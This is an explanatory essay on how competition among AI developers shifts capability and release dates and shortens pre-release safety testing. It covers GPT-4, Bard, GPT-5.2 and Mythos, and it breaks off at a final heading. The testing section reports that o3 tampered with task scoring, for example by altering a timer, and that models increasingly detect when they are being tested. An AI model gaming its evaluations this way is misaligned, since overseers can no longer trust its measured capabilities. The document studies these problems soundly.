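# How competition affects when AI capabilities exist and when they are released

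## The date a capability exists and the date it is released

A few companies build frontier models, the AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently make. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and people often describe this competition as a race that speeds up AI.

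The claim that competition speeds up AI can mean two things. The release claim is that a company with a close rival may test a finished model for less time and release it sooner, which gives the public earlier access to a system that already exists. The capability claim is that competition may attract so much money and talent that somebody builds the model earlier than anyone would have in a less competitive industry. In that case, the system itself exists earlier, along with whatever people go on to build with it.

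The difference matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Selling a chatbot three months early could bring transformative AI nearer by more or less than three months, or not at all, depending on how the early sale affects later research.

### From training to general release

A developer first pre-trains a large neural network by feeding it a huge body of text and adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. This takes a great deal of hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and needs careful prompting to answer a question at all. Further training,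 called post-training, turns it into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training favours the kind they prefer.

Staff usually start working with the model before anyone else. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, for real work and not just as an experiment. Staff often get versions with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Testing for dangers overlaps with this internal use. The developer then gives access to chosen partners or a waiting list, which is limited release, and later to anyone who pays or signs up, which is general release.

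GPT-4 is the best-documented older example. It finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack the model and probe it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's own staff used it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-4*. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and announced the model on 14 March, according to software developer Simon Willison's log of AI news. Access was still released in stages. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model with a usage cap, outside programmers joined a waiting list, and only one partner company could use the model's ability to read images.

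Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through similar stages much faster in 2026, but stopped short of general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes pre-training, then post-training, with "snapshots" saved along the way. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that tests AI systems, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can do harm while only its developer has it, and so should be checked at this stage. Internal use began on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced that a few partners would get the model for defensive cybersecurity. It decided against general release largely because the model was so good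 at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### An identity and its limit

The capability date is the date on which some developer first has a system that can do a given thing, whether or not anyone outside knows. The release date is the date on which outsiders can use that system. The release lag is the time between them, so by definition:

**release date = capability date + release lag**

GPT-4 existed in August 2022 and was released in March 2023, a lag of about seven months. The lag includes the time staff or outside evaluators spend checking the system for dangers. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Outside testers do not count as users here, and when access comes in stages, one has to specify which release is meant. Mythos Preview, for example, had a lag of at least six weeks to limited release, while its lag to general release has no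 end date.

An identity of this kind cannot settle what causes what. It does force any change in the release date to come from somewhere:

**change in release date = change in capability date + change in release lag**

If pressure from a rival had led OpenAI to cut the lag between having GPT-4 and releasing it from seven months to one, the public would have had GPT-4 in September 2022, six months sooner. The capability date would not have changed. Releasing GPT-4 as soon as it existed would have gained only one more month. A race that only shortens the lag can't advance a release by more than the lag, because nobody can release a system before it exists.

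Competition could bring the capability date forward by more than the gap between training and launch, which was seven months for GPT-4. If competition had doubled research budgets years before, GPT-4 might have existed a year earlier, or even three. The available chips, ideas and people would have limited how much earlier.

| Case | Capability date | Release lag | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
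| What happened | August 2022 | 7 months | March 2023 |
| Lag cut to one month | August 2022 | 1 month | September 2022 |
| Capability six months earlier | February 2022 | 7 months | September 2022 |
| Capability two years earlier | August 2020 | 7 months | March 2021 |
| Capability six months earlier, release held back | February 2022 | 13 months | March 2023 |

Every row below the first is hypothetical, and the release dates repeat on purpose. OpenAI could have launched the model in September 2022 by skipping six months of work after training or by training it six months sooner, and an outsider would have seen the same launch either way. If OpenAI had built the model early and then held it back, an outsider would have noticed no difference.

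The limit also holds over a series of models. Suppose a developer reaches a new level of capability every twelve months and releases each model seven months later. If it cuts the lag to one month and keeps it there, the next release arrives six months after the previous one, but later releases are again twelve months apart. To outsiders, progress seems to double in speed for one cycle, although the pace of research hasn't changed. To shorten the interval between releases permanently, the developer would have to reach new levels of capability more often.

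All of this assumes that shortening the lag between a capability's existence and its release doesn't change when later capabilities exist, which may be wrong. OpenAI's 2023 system card defined "acceleration risk" to include both declining safety standards and accelerated AI timelines.

### Why the capability date has soft edges

August 2022 works well as GPT-4's capability date for some abilities, such as taking exams, but badly for others. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes such results mainly to pre-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the version trained with human feedback, so the months of further work added little to these scores.

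For other abilities, August is too early a date. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and they could not. But the centre never had access to the version that OpenAI launched, which could take in longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. Limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI therefore spent some of the seven months making the system more capable, and a GPT-4 released in September 2022 would have been weaker and less safe than the one released in March. For any ability that arrived during those months, the lag before release was shorter than seven months, and OpenAI had less to gain by hurrying.

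Tools make it even harder to date a capability. In one of OpenAI's tests, an expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers' catalogues. The combined system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. A text model cannot check a catalogue by itself, so this capability did not exist until the expert connected the model to the tools.

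*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that people apply after the initial training, such as better prompts, web browsing and software that organises a model's work into steps. It compared them by estimating how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. The figures are rough, the paper reports no new experiments, and each technique helps with different tasks. But the general direction has held up. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that developers were getting more of their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

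Under the definition above, an ability that is latent in a model does not count as existing until someone brings it out, because until then no one has a system that can do the task. The capability date therefore depends on how hard people have tried to bring the ability out, and any serious claim about that date should name the task, the success rate and the tools allowed. Sometimes outsiders bring the ability out first, since the techniques require few resources and many people can apply them. The capability then appears after the model's release, so there is no delay between capability and release for competition to shorten.

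There may be no single date on which a capability begins to exist inside a company. Kwon and Casper point out that customers want stable versions but staff can do without them, so developers can adjust an internal system continuously. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which means people were relying on the model before it was finished. The paper also counts a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research inside the company, even when the public can buy it too. A list of internally deployed models therefore doesn't measure how much capability a company is holding back.

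Outsiders know little about how developers use models before release. User reports, press coverage and independent research provide evidence about released models, but internal use is visible only if the developer discloses it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available internally for six months, but only that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have had a period of internal use as well. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is also unclear whether developers test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell. Competition also makes the dates harder to find. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape", along with safety, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method.

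The gap between the two dates may widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on what AI companies would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. These percentages are weak evidence because they reflect the opinions of a small group. One participant described a plausible way for a model to stay internal, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a cheaper model trained to imitate it. The model that first had the capability would then have no release date.

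### Racing, and being in a race

Racing, in the sense that matters for these dates, means that a developer works or releases faster than it would without rivals. Whether the situation rewards doing so is a separate question, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to conflating the two. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

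Grace argues against the claim that a company must go fast, whatever the harm to others, because its rivals will never stop. That claim holds only if the incentives are those of a race. The release claim and the capability claim don't depend on this, because developers who wrongly believe that speed benefits them can still change the dates by cutting their testing or doubling their spending. The incentives matter more when someone proposes slowing down. Developers who are wrong about their own interests could in principle be persuaded not to race, whereas those who are right would need some assurance about what the others will do.

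Which date matters to a company also depends on how it expects to benefit. If the reward goes to whoever sells first, it depends on the release date. A company that wants a powerful model for its own research gains from having it early and may have good reason to release nothing.

### What would count as evidence

If competition speeds up release, developers with close rivals should have a shorter lag between developing a given capability and releasing it than they would without those rivals. To test this, a researcher needs both dates for a series of models and some variation in how close the rivals were. Lags that stayed the same or grew as rivals caught up would be evidence against the claim. Shorter lags would not prove it, since better automated tests can also reduce the time before release.

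The capability claim is that, with competition, the first developer to reach a given capability does so earlier than any developer would have without it. Suppose that without competition one company would reach a capability in 2027 and a second in 2029, and that rivalry brings the second company forward to 2028. The capability still first exists in 2027. Speeding up the second company changes that date only if it overtakes the first or pushes the first to go faster. Evidence for the claim has to bear on what would have happened without competition, so it has to come from things like research budgets, computing power and hiring at the leading companies, rather than from launch dates.

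Both claims can be true of the same model, and delays can also affect both dates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of Astra's development, as well as its release, while the company strengthened its safeguards. With enough dates, the two effects can be separated by subtraction. If competition brought a launch forward by eight months and cut the lag between capability and release from seven months to two, the shorter lag accounts for five of the eight months and an earlier capability date for the other three.

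## Why a rival makes a developer release sooner

A developer with a working model can release it now or keep improving it. Waiting gives the developer a better product but delays its income, and a rival may reach customers first. Economists call it preemption when a firm acts earlier than would otherwise be best so that a rival does not act first. Preemption is the main theoretical reason to expect competition to lead to earlier releases.

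### The preemption argument

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper with time, so both firms would like to wait, but whoever adopts first takes profit from the other. If one firm plans to adopt in June, its rival does better by adopting in May, and then the first firm does better by adopting in April. Competition to be first moves the date earlier until the first and second adopters earn the same profit.

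Fudenberg and Tirole showed that this equal-profit result does not generally hold for more than two firms. They also found an exception for two firms. If a firm gains little enough by going first, both can wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them better.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the argument to AI. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that Qi marks "preliminary and incomplete", and two of its results don't follow from its own equations, as the arithmetic below shows. Qi assumes that two developers start work at the same time and each release one model. In this set-up, a model's quality depends only on how long its developer has worked on it, and each month adds less than the month before. A rival doesn't make either developer learn faster, so competition can change only when a developer stops improving its model and releases it.

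### A worked example

Suppose a model's quality after t months of development is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where 1 is the best the model could ever be. Suppose also that income loses about 1% of its value for every month the developer has to wait for it. A release in month t is then worth

**market share × e^(−0.01t) × (1 − e^(−0.1t))**

A developer without rivals has the whole market and only needs to decide how long to keep working. It should release once another month of work would raise quality by only 1%. This happens when e^(0.1t) = 11, so t = 10 × ln 11, or about 24 months.

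The developer now has an identical rival. Whoever releases first gets 60% of the market and the other gets 40%, or each gets half if they release at the same moment. Once its rival has released, a developer can't gain market share by hurrying, so it takes the full 24 months. In the payoffs below, 100 is the value of a perfect model sold today to the whole market.

| Month of first release | Quality at that point | Payoff for going first | Payoff for each in a tie | Payoff for going second, in month 24 |
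|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 15 | 13 | 29 |
| 7.2 | 51% | 29 | 24 | 29 |
| 12 | 70% | 37 | 31 | 29 |
| 24 | 91% | 43 | 36 | 29 |

If both developers plan to release in month 24, each expects a payoff of 36. Either could get 43 by releasing a day earlier, so the other has to plan for an even earlier day. The same reasoning applies in month 12, when a tie is worth 31 and releasing slightly sooner is worth 37. The incentive to release first disappears at about month 7.2, when releasing first and releasing second are both worth 29. Before then, a developer would rather let its rival release a poor model first.

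The result depends heavily on how much a developer gains by releasing first. Even a 51:49 split brings the first release forward from 24 months to about 17, and the 70:30 split that Qi uses in a numerical illustration brings it forward to under four months. Fudenberg and Tirole's exception cannot occur here, because a developer in Qi's model collects the entire first-mover bonus for being one day early, although real customers would hardly notice a day.

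The advantage of being first may not be large in AI. Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had an early lead in selling models for coding, but that by some figures Anthropic now has a larger share of that market. A developer may still release a model sooner if it believes that being first is valuable, even where the advantage is small.

Qi also argues that more competitors mean earlier releases. With three developers and the other numbers unchanged, the two later developers would get 20% each, and the first release would move to about month 2.8. This assumes that the first developer keeps its 60% however many others enter, and that the later ones get equal shares regardless of order. If more competitors also reduce the first developer's share, the effect is smaller.

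### Do both developers release early?

Qi's formal result has both developers releasing at the early date, but the table shows why that can't be right. If both release in month 7.2, they tie and each gets 24. Either one could get 29 by waiting until month 24 instead. In Qi's own worked example, the second developer does wait, which contradicts the formal result. In the proof, Qi mentions randomising "to handle the simultaneous case", but that wouldn't make either developer choose to tie.

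In the consistent version, one developer releases at about month 7 and the other at about month 24. Each makes a profit of 29, which matches Fudenberg and Tirole's finding of equal profits. The public gets its first model 17 months sooner than it would from a lone developer, but that model is only 51% as good as it could be. A model that is 91% as good as it could be comes out in month 24 with or without a rival.

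A lone developer would also have had the 51% model in month 7, but would have kept it in the lab and continued working. Competition therefore cuts the release lag for that level of quality from about 17 months to zero, without changing the date when any capability first exists. Those dates stay the same because Qi's model fixes the quality curve in advance, so the model can't show whether competition makes capabilities exist earlier.

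The correction also changes the theory's prediction. If only the leader releases early, the equations predict a long gap between releases, whereas Qi expects rivals' releases to cluster. Qi points to November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all launched models within two weeks. That cluster is a problem for the corrected model, unless something it omits makes the second developer hurry too.

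### Would a compulsory waiting period help?

A government might try to slow such a race by making developers wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it. Qi argues that this would backfire. With a three-month wait, on Qi's account, developers would declare their models finished three months earlier, at about month 4.2, and still release them in month 7.2. Quality at release would fall from 51% to 34%.

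The argument holds only if the developer must stop improving the model once it has submitted it for review, which Qi calls quality lock-in. Drug companies, for example, can't reformulate a drug while regulators review it. Qi thinks China's pre-release filing system for AI services has a similar effect, but treats whether this lowers quality as an open empirical question.

Even with lock-in, the conclusion doesn't follow from the equations. A three-month wait postpones income for both developers and lowers both payoffs by the same 3%, so going first still becomes more profitable than going second at month 7.2. The leader would submit its model then and release it in month 10.2, with quality still at 51%. Qi's appendix cancels the delay from both sides but then subtracts it anyway.

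Without lock-in, developers can keep working during the wait, so their payoffs depend only on the release date. The leader would submit its model in month 4.2 and still release it in month 7.2 at the usual 51%, as it would without the rule. Qi's claim that the wait would push release back to month 10.2 and improve the model therefore doesn't follow either.

Qi's worry could still come true if something external fixed the release date. Suppose a developer subject to the rule wants to launch at the same time as an exempt foreign rival. It has to freeze its model three months before the rival does, so it releases a worse model. The risk comes from lock-in combined with a rule that covers only some competitors.

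Qi recommends minimum quality standards instead of waiting periods, because a standard keeps a developer working until the model is good enough. This also relies on the assumption that better models do less harm. But Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills, and improving those skills would have made the problem worse.

### Google and Bard

Showing that a rival moved a release date requires knowing when the developer would otherwise have released the model and whether the model already existed. Launch dates alone can mislead. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so the four months between the releases of GPT-3.5 (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) are weak evidence of how long GPT-4 took to build. Qi treats this interval, which followed a 29-month gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as a sign that competition shortens the time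 between releases.

Google's response to ChatGPT is a better case, because the company described its plans before and after it changed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had already announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 (World Economic Forum, *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival*, 2023). In 2022 a Google engineer found LaMDA convincing enough to call it sentient (Fortune, 2023).

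At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was losing its edge to less cautious companies. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, Gizmodo reported. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that they also told staff Google's capabilities were similar to OpenAI's. LaMDA's history supports that claim, though executives might have made it anyway to reassure worried employees.

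Google then reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. A Google vice president described the request as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz, which drew on a *Wired* feature based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a chatbot called Bard and opened it to selected testers (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*).

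Google never published an earlier schedule for Bard. ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* calls it "unknown" whether ChatGPT hastened Bard's unveiling, though it describes the launch as sudden and says reports had speculated about a May date. If those reports were right, Google brought the unveiling forward by about three months. ITPro also quotes John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product. His account and Google's change of course between December and February make it likely that ChatGPT shortened the lag, though nobody outside Google can tell by how much.

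The underlying capability was at least 21 months old when Google announced Bard, though the product was newer. Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, which Google chose because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened Bard to the public, Google called it an early experiment and included a sample answer in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. As in Qi's model, competition seems to have led Google to release something it would otherwise have kept working on.

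Google's case is harder to explain with the theory. ChatGPT was already out, so Google was second. In Qi's model, the second developer doesn't hurry, because it gets 40% of the market whether it releases the next day or 17 months later. Google had no guaranteed share. If a developer loses more customers each month it has no product, it has reason to hurry even when it can no longer be first. This may also explain why rival launches come in clusters.

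### Altman's promise after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In a post on X quoted by The Hill, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases".

Sam Altman, the head of a leading developer, says outright that a rival will make OpenAI release sooner. His statement is weak evidence that a date moved, because he didn't name the models, the dates he had planned or the new ones. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, the model existed before R1 came out, and hurrying would have shortened only the lag between its existence and its release. But that is a guess, Altman was only making a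 promise, and he had an obvious reason to tell customers and investors that more was on the way.

### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

The case with the most precise dates began when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

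Ten days is too short to build such a model, and Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 "for many months". Selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so Kahn concludes that OpenAI had completed it before the memo. The code red therefore can't have changed when the model first existed, though OpenAI may have kept adjusting it until launch.

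Sources disagree about whether the code red changed GPT-5.2's release date. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* relays a report in *The Verge* that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and moved it up under pressure from competitors. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, some employees apparently wanted to delay the launch to improve the model further. Simo said the code red helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), she also denied that OpenAI had rushed, and said the company works on several versions of its models at a time.

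These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model can take months to develop and still be released a week or two early. Simo also had good reason to play down the hurry, since OpenAI was facing lawsuits and criticism over rushing models to market. However, the reports that OpenAI had planned a later release rest on unnamed sources. Even if they are right, moving the release from later in December to the 11th brought it forward by only 20 days at most.

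Rivalry also delayed some of OpenAI's work. Altman's memo told staff to put off work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, so that more people and computing power could go to ChatGPT. Counting only GPT-5.2 therefore overstates how much competition sped up OpenAI's releases as a whole. The threat from Gemini 3 may also have been smaller than it looked. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt the company's figures less than it had feared.

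### Delays in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause building or releasing stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Qi presents this as direct confirmation that competition undermines voluntary restraint. Anthropic did cite rivals as a reason to remove a possible cause of delay, but no particular release date changed as a result. Two months later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its rivals were as active as before.

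OpenAI delayed Astra in August because of similar worries about cyberattacks. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for that reason.

Qi's basic model does not allow for such a decision, because a developer in it bears none of the harm its AI does. When Qi adds a tax equal to the expected harm, the first release comes about twice as late. Fear of an accident, a lawsuit or a loss of trust can work like a tax, and Google's worries about its reputation in December 2022 had much the same effect. OpenAI still had rivals in August 2026, but by then releasing Astra too soon could have done much more damage than the embarrassment of a chatbot making a minor mistake.

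## How competition affects safety testing before release

A developer in a hurry can spend less time checking a model for dangers, as well as releasing it less polished. The testing window is the part of the release lag in which staff or outside evaluators do this checking. They check, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Outside evaluators can't start until the developer gives them access, so the developer can shorten their window by granting access late.

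### Testing windows since GPT-4

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its next major model, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed through the safety tests in about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

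The best-known complaint concerns o3, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. On 11 April 2025, days before the launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to test its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person familiar with the o3 tests said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that it now wanted to release the technology faster because demand was higher.

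OpenAI wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety document it published with the models in April 2025, that an evaluation by METR, an outside group, spanned 15 days.

That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it said the model beat some of its existing models at programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an excerpt in AllSides (2025). OpenAI may have run the safety tests, but outsiders can't check without a system card.

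Complaints continued in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies twice, and their answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026) add a few more figures.

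| Model | Testing window | Who reported it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months, including safety research and further work on the model | OpenAI | Making the model safer |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About one week | The Washington Post | OpenAI had already planned the launch |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Undisclosed, with no system card | TechCrunch, in AllSides | "Not a frontier model" |
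| o3, April 2025 | Days, for some testers | Financial Times, in The Decoder | Keeping pace with rivals |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days, for METR | OpenAI | None |
| Zhipu's model in the 2025 survey | More than three weeks, for the outside group with the longest access | Zhipu, to the Future of Life Institute | None |
| xAI's model in the 2025 survey | No outside testing | xAI, to the Future of Life Institute | None |
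| Two companies' leading models, 2026 | More than two weeks, for the outside group with the longest access | The companies, to the Future of Life Institute | None |
| Unnamed models, by July 2026 | Days instead of weeks, for some testers | Testers, to Axios | Voluntary access |

### How far the windows have really shrunk

The six months reported for GPT-4 and the few days reported for o3 can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. The six months covered OpenAI's whole safety programme, including changes to the model. The few days were the time particular people were given to run their tests on o3. Even METR's 15 days covers only one group's work.

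The surveys are more directly comparable, because both asked for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. Companies chose from five brackets, from less than a week to more than five weeks. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" for o3, which is consistent with METR's 15 days. In 2026, two companies chose the same bracket for their latest models.

These answers show no general collapse in outside testing between 2025 and 2026. The testers' complaints could still be accurate, since a company can give one group 15 days and five others three days each. Only a handful of companies answered, and nobody checked their answers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, reported the clearest fall. In 2025 it reported more than three weeks of outside access, though it also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators. In 2026 it reported no outside testing.

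OpenAI may have arranged more testing in total while giving some testers less time. For o3, it named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, it named both institutes again and five private organisations. Some testers attacked the safeguards, and others measured the model's abilities in biology or hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute also received prototypes of the safeguards and details of how OpenAI's monitoring worked. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, a panel of seven experts ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, largely because of its broad tests and varied outside testers, but gave the company only a C+.

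A short testing window doesn't always mean a short release lag. OpenAI had unveiled o3 by late January 2025 and released it in mid-April, so some version of the model existed for more than two months before the public could use it. METR's 15 days of testing were a small part of that time. Cutting the tests brings a launch forward only if they are delaying it. For example, if a developer needs until 1 April to finish training and prepare its servers, and the safety tests would end on 15 March, cutting a week from the tests doesn't change the launch date.

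Developers can also run tests while training continues. OpenAI gives outside groups early checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through development), according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This shortens the delay before release without reducing the time for testing, but the evaluators may test something different from what the public gets. A former technical employee told the Financial Times this was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

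Even if OpenAI had cut the whole testing window from six months to 15 days, and each day saved had brought the release forward by a day, the public would have had o3 only about five and a half months sooner than under GPT-4's schedule.

### What a short test can miss

METR said it evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Its main result was that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. METR expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. A hurried test therefore tends to understate what a model can do, and the developer then decides whether to release it based on a number that is too low.

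Within fifteen days, METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its tests might not have detected this.

Other dangers take longer to find. A person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Evaluators given 15 days would have had to work about four times as fast to find them.

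Some tests also need long preparation. To learn how much a determined criminal could get out of a model, testers can give it extra training on specialised material, such as virology papers, and then retest it. This requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released before o3, included a result of this kind only for GPT-4o, so OpenAI had published no results on how much a criminal could get out of o3-mini this way.

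### Explanations other than rivalry

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that it had automated many of its tests and so needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation surely explains part of the change, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But automation alone would have let testers finish the same work sooner, and they told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough. METR also said it could have got better performance from o3 with more effort. OpenAI's automated tests don't speed up outside groups that design and run their own.

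Another possibility is that newer models need less checking because they differ less from their predecessors. OpenAI gave this explanation for GPT-4.1. Google treats some of its releases similarly. In the 2026 survey, it said its safety policy counted Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship model, although it had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still had outside groups test 3.1 Pro. The argument is reasonable for minor updates if someone tracks how much they add up to.

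METR found that o3 was more capable than any other public model it had measured, and by a larger margin than the earlier trend had led it to expect, so shorter safety testing can't be justified on the grounds that o3 was a small advance. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that o3 fell short of the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. But OpenAI needed the tests to learn that, so the conclusion can't justify having shortened them.

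Developers also release models more often now, which can leave less time to test each one. A team that could spend 12 months of work on a single annual release can spend an average of only three months on each of four. There is some evidence that METR is short of testing capacity. It had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, which OpenAI attributed to METR's limited capacity and to a longer joint study of the risks from AI research and loss of control. Competition may be part of the reason releases are more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, during its "code red" over Google. If competition does lead to more releases than testers can keep up with, it shortens the tests even if no one decides to cut them.

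Computing power is scarce as well. Outside researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. OpenAI, Google and Meta said in 2026 that they limited evaluators' usage, though less strictly than that of ordinary customers. This scarcity can't explain why testers get fewer days. It reduces what they can learn in a day, so if anything they would need more time to do the same work.

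Two other difficulties that Axios describes also make a given testing window less useful without shortening it. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they already score so high on many standard tests that the results provide little information. Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each.

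Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that developers voluntarily let outsiders test their unreleased models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this explains both the short testing windows and the limited access. A company without competitors could treat its evaluators the same way, because a delay would still cost it revenue and a critical report would still embarrass it.

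The evidence therefore shows that automation can't fully explain the hurried testing of o3, and that small improvements can't explain it at all. It doesn't show whether OpenAI hurried because of pressure from rivals or because it simply wanted to earn money sooner. DeepSeek can't have started the trend, since OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o eight months before DeepSeek released R1. The remaining evidence comes from anonymous insiders who said competition was the reason for the hurry. They were in a position to know, and their complaint fits METR's public remarks, but there is no similar developer without rivals to compare with OpenAI. Competitive pressure also doesn't always lead to a faster release. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back powerful models in 2026 while their rivals carried on.

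### Rules that depend on what rivals do

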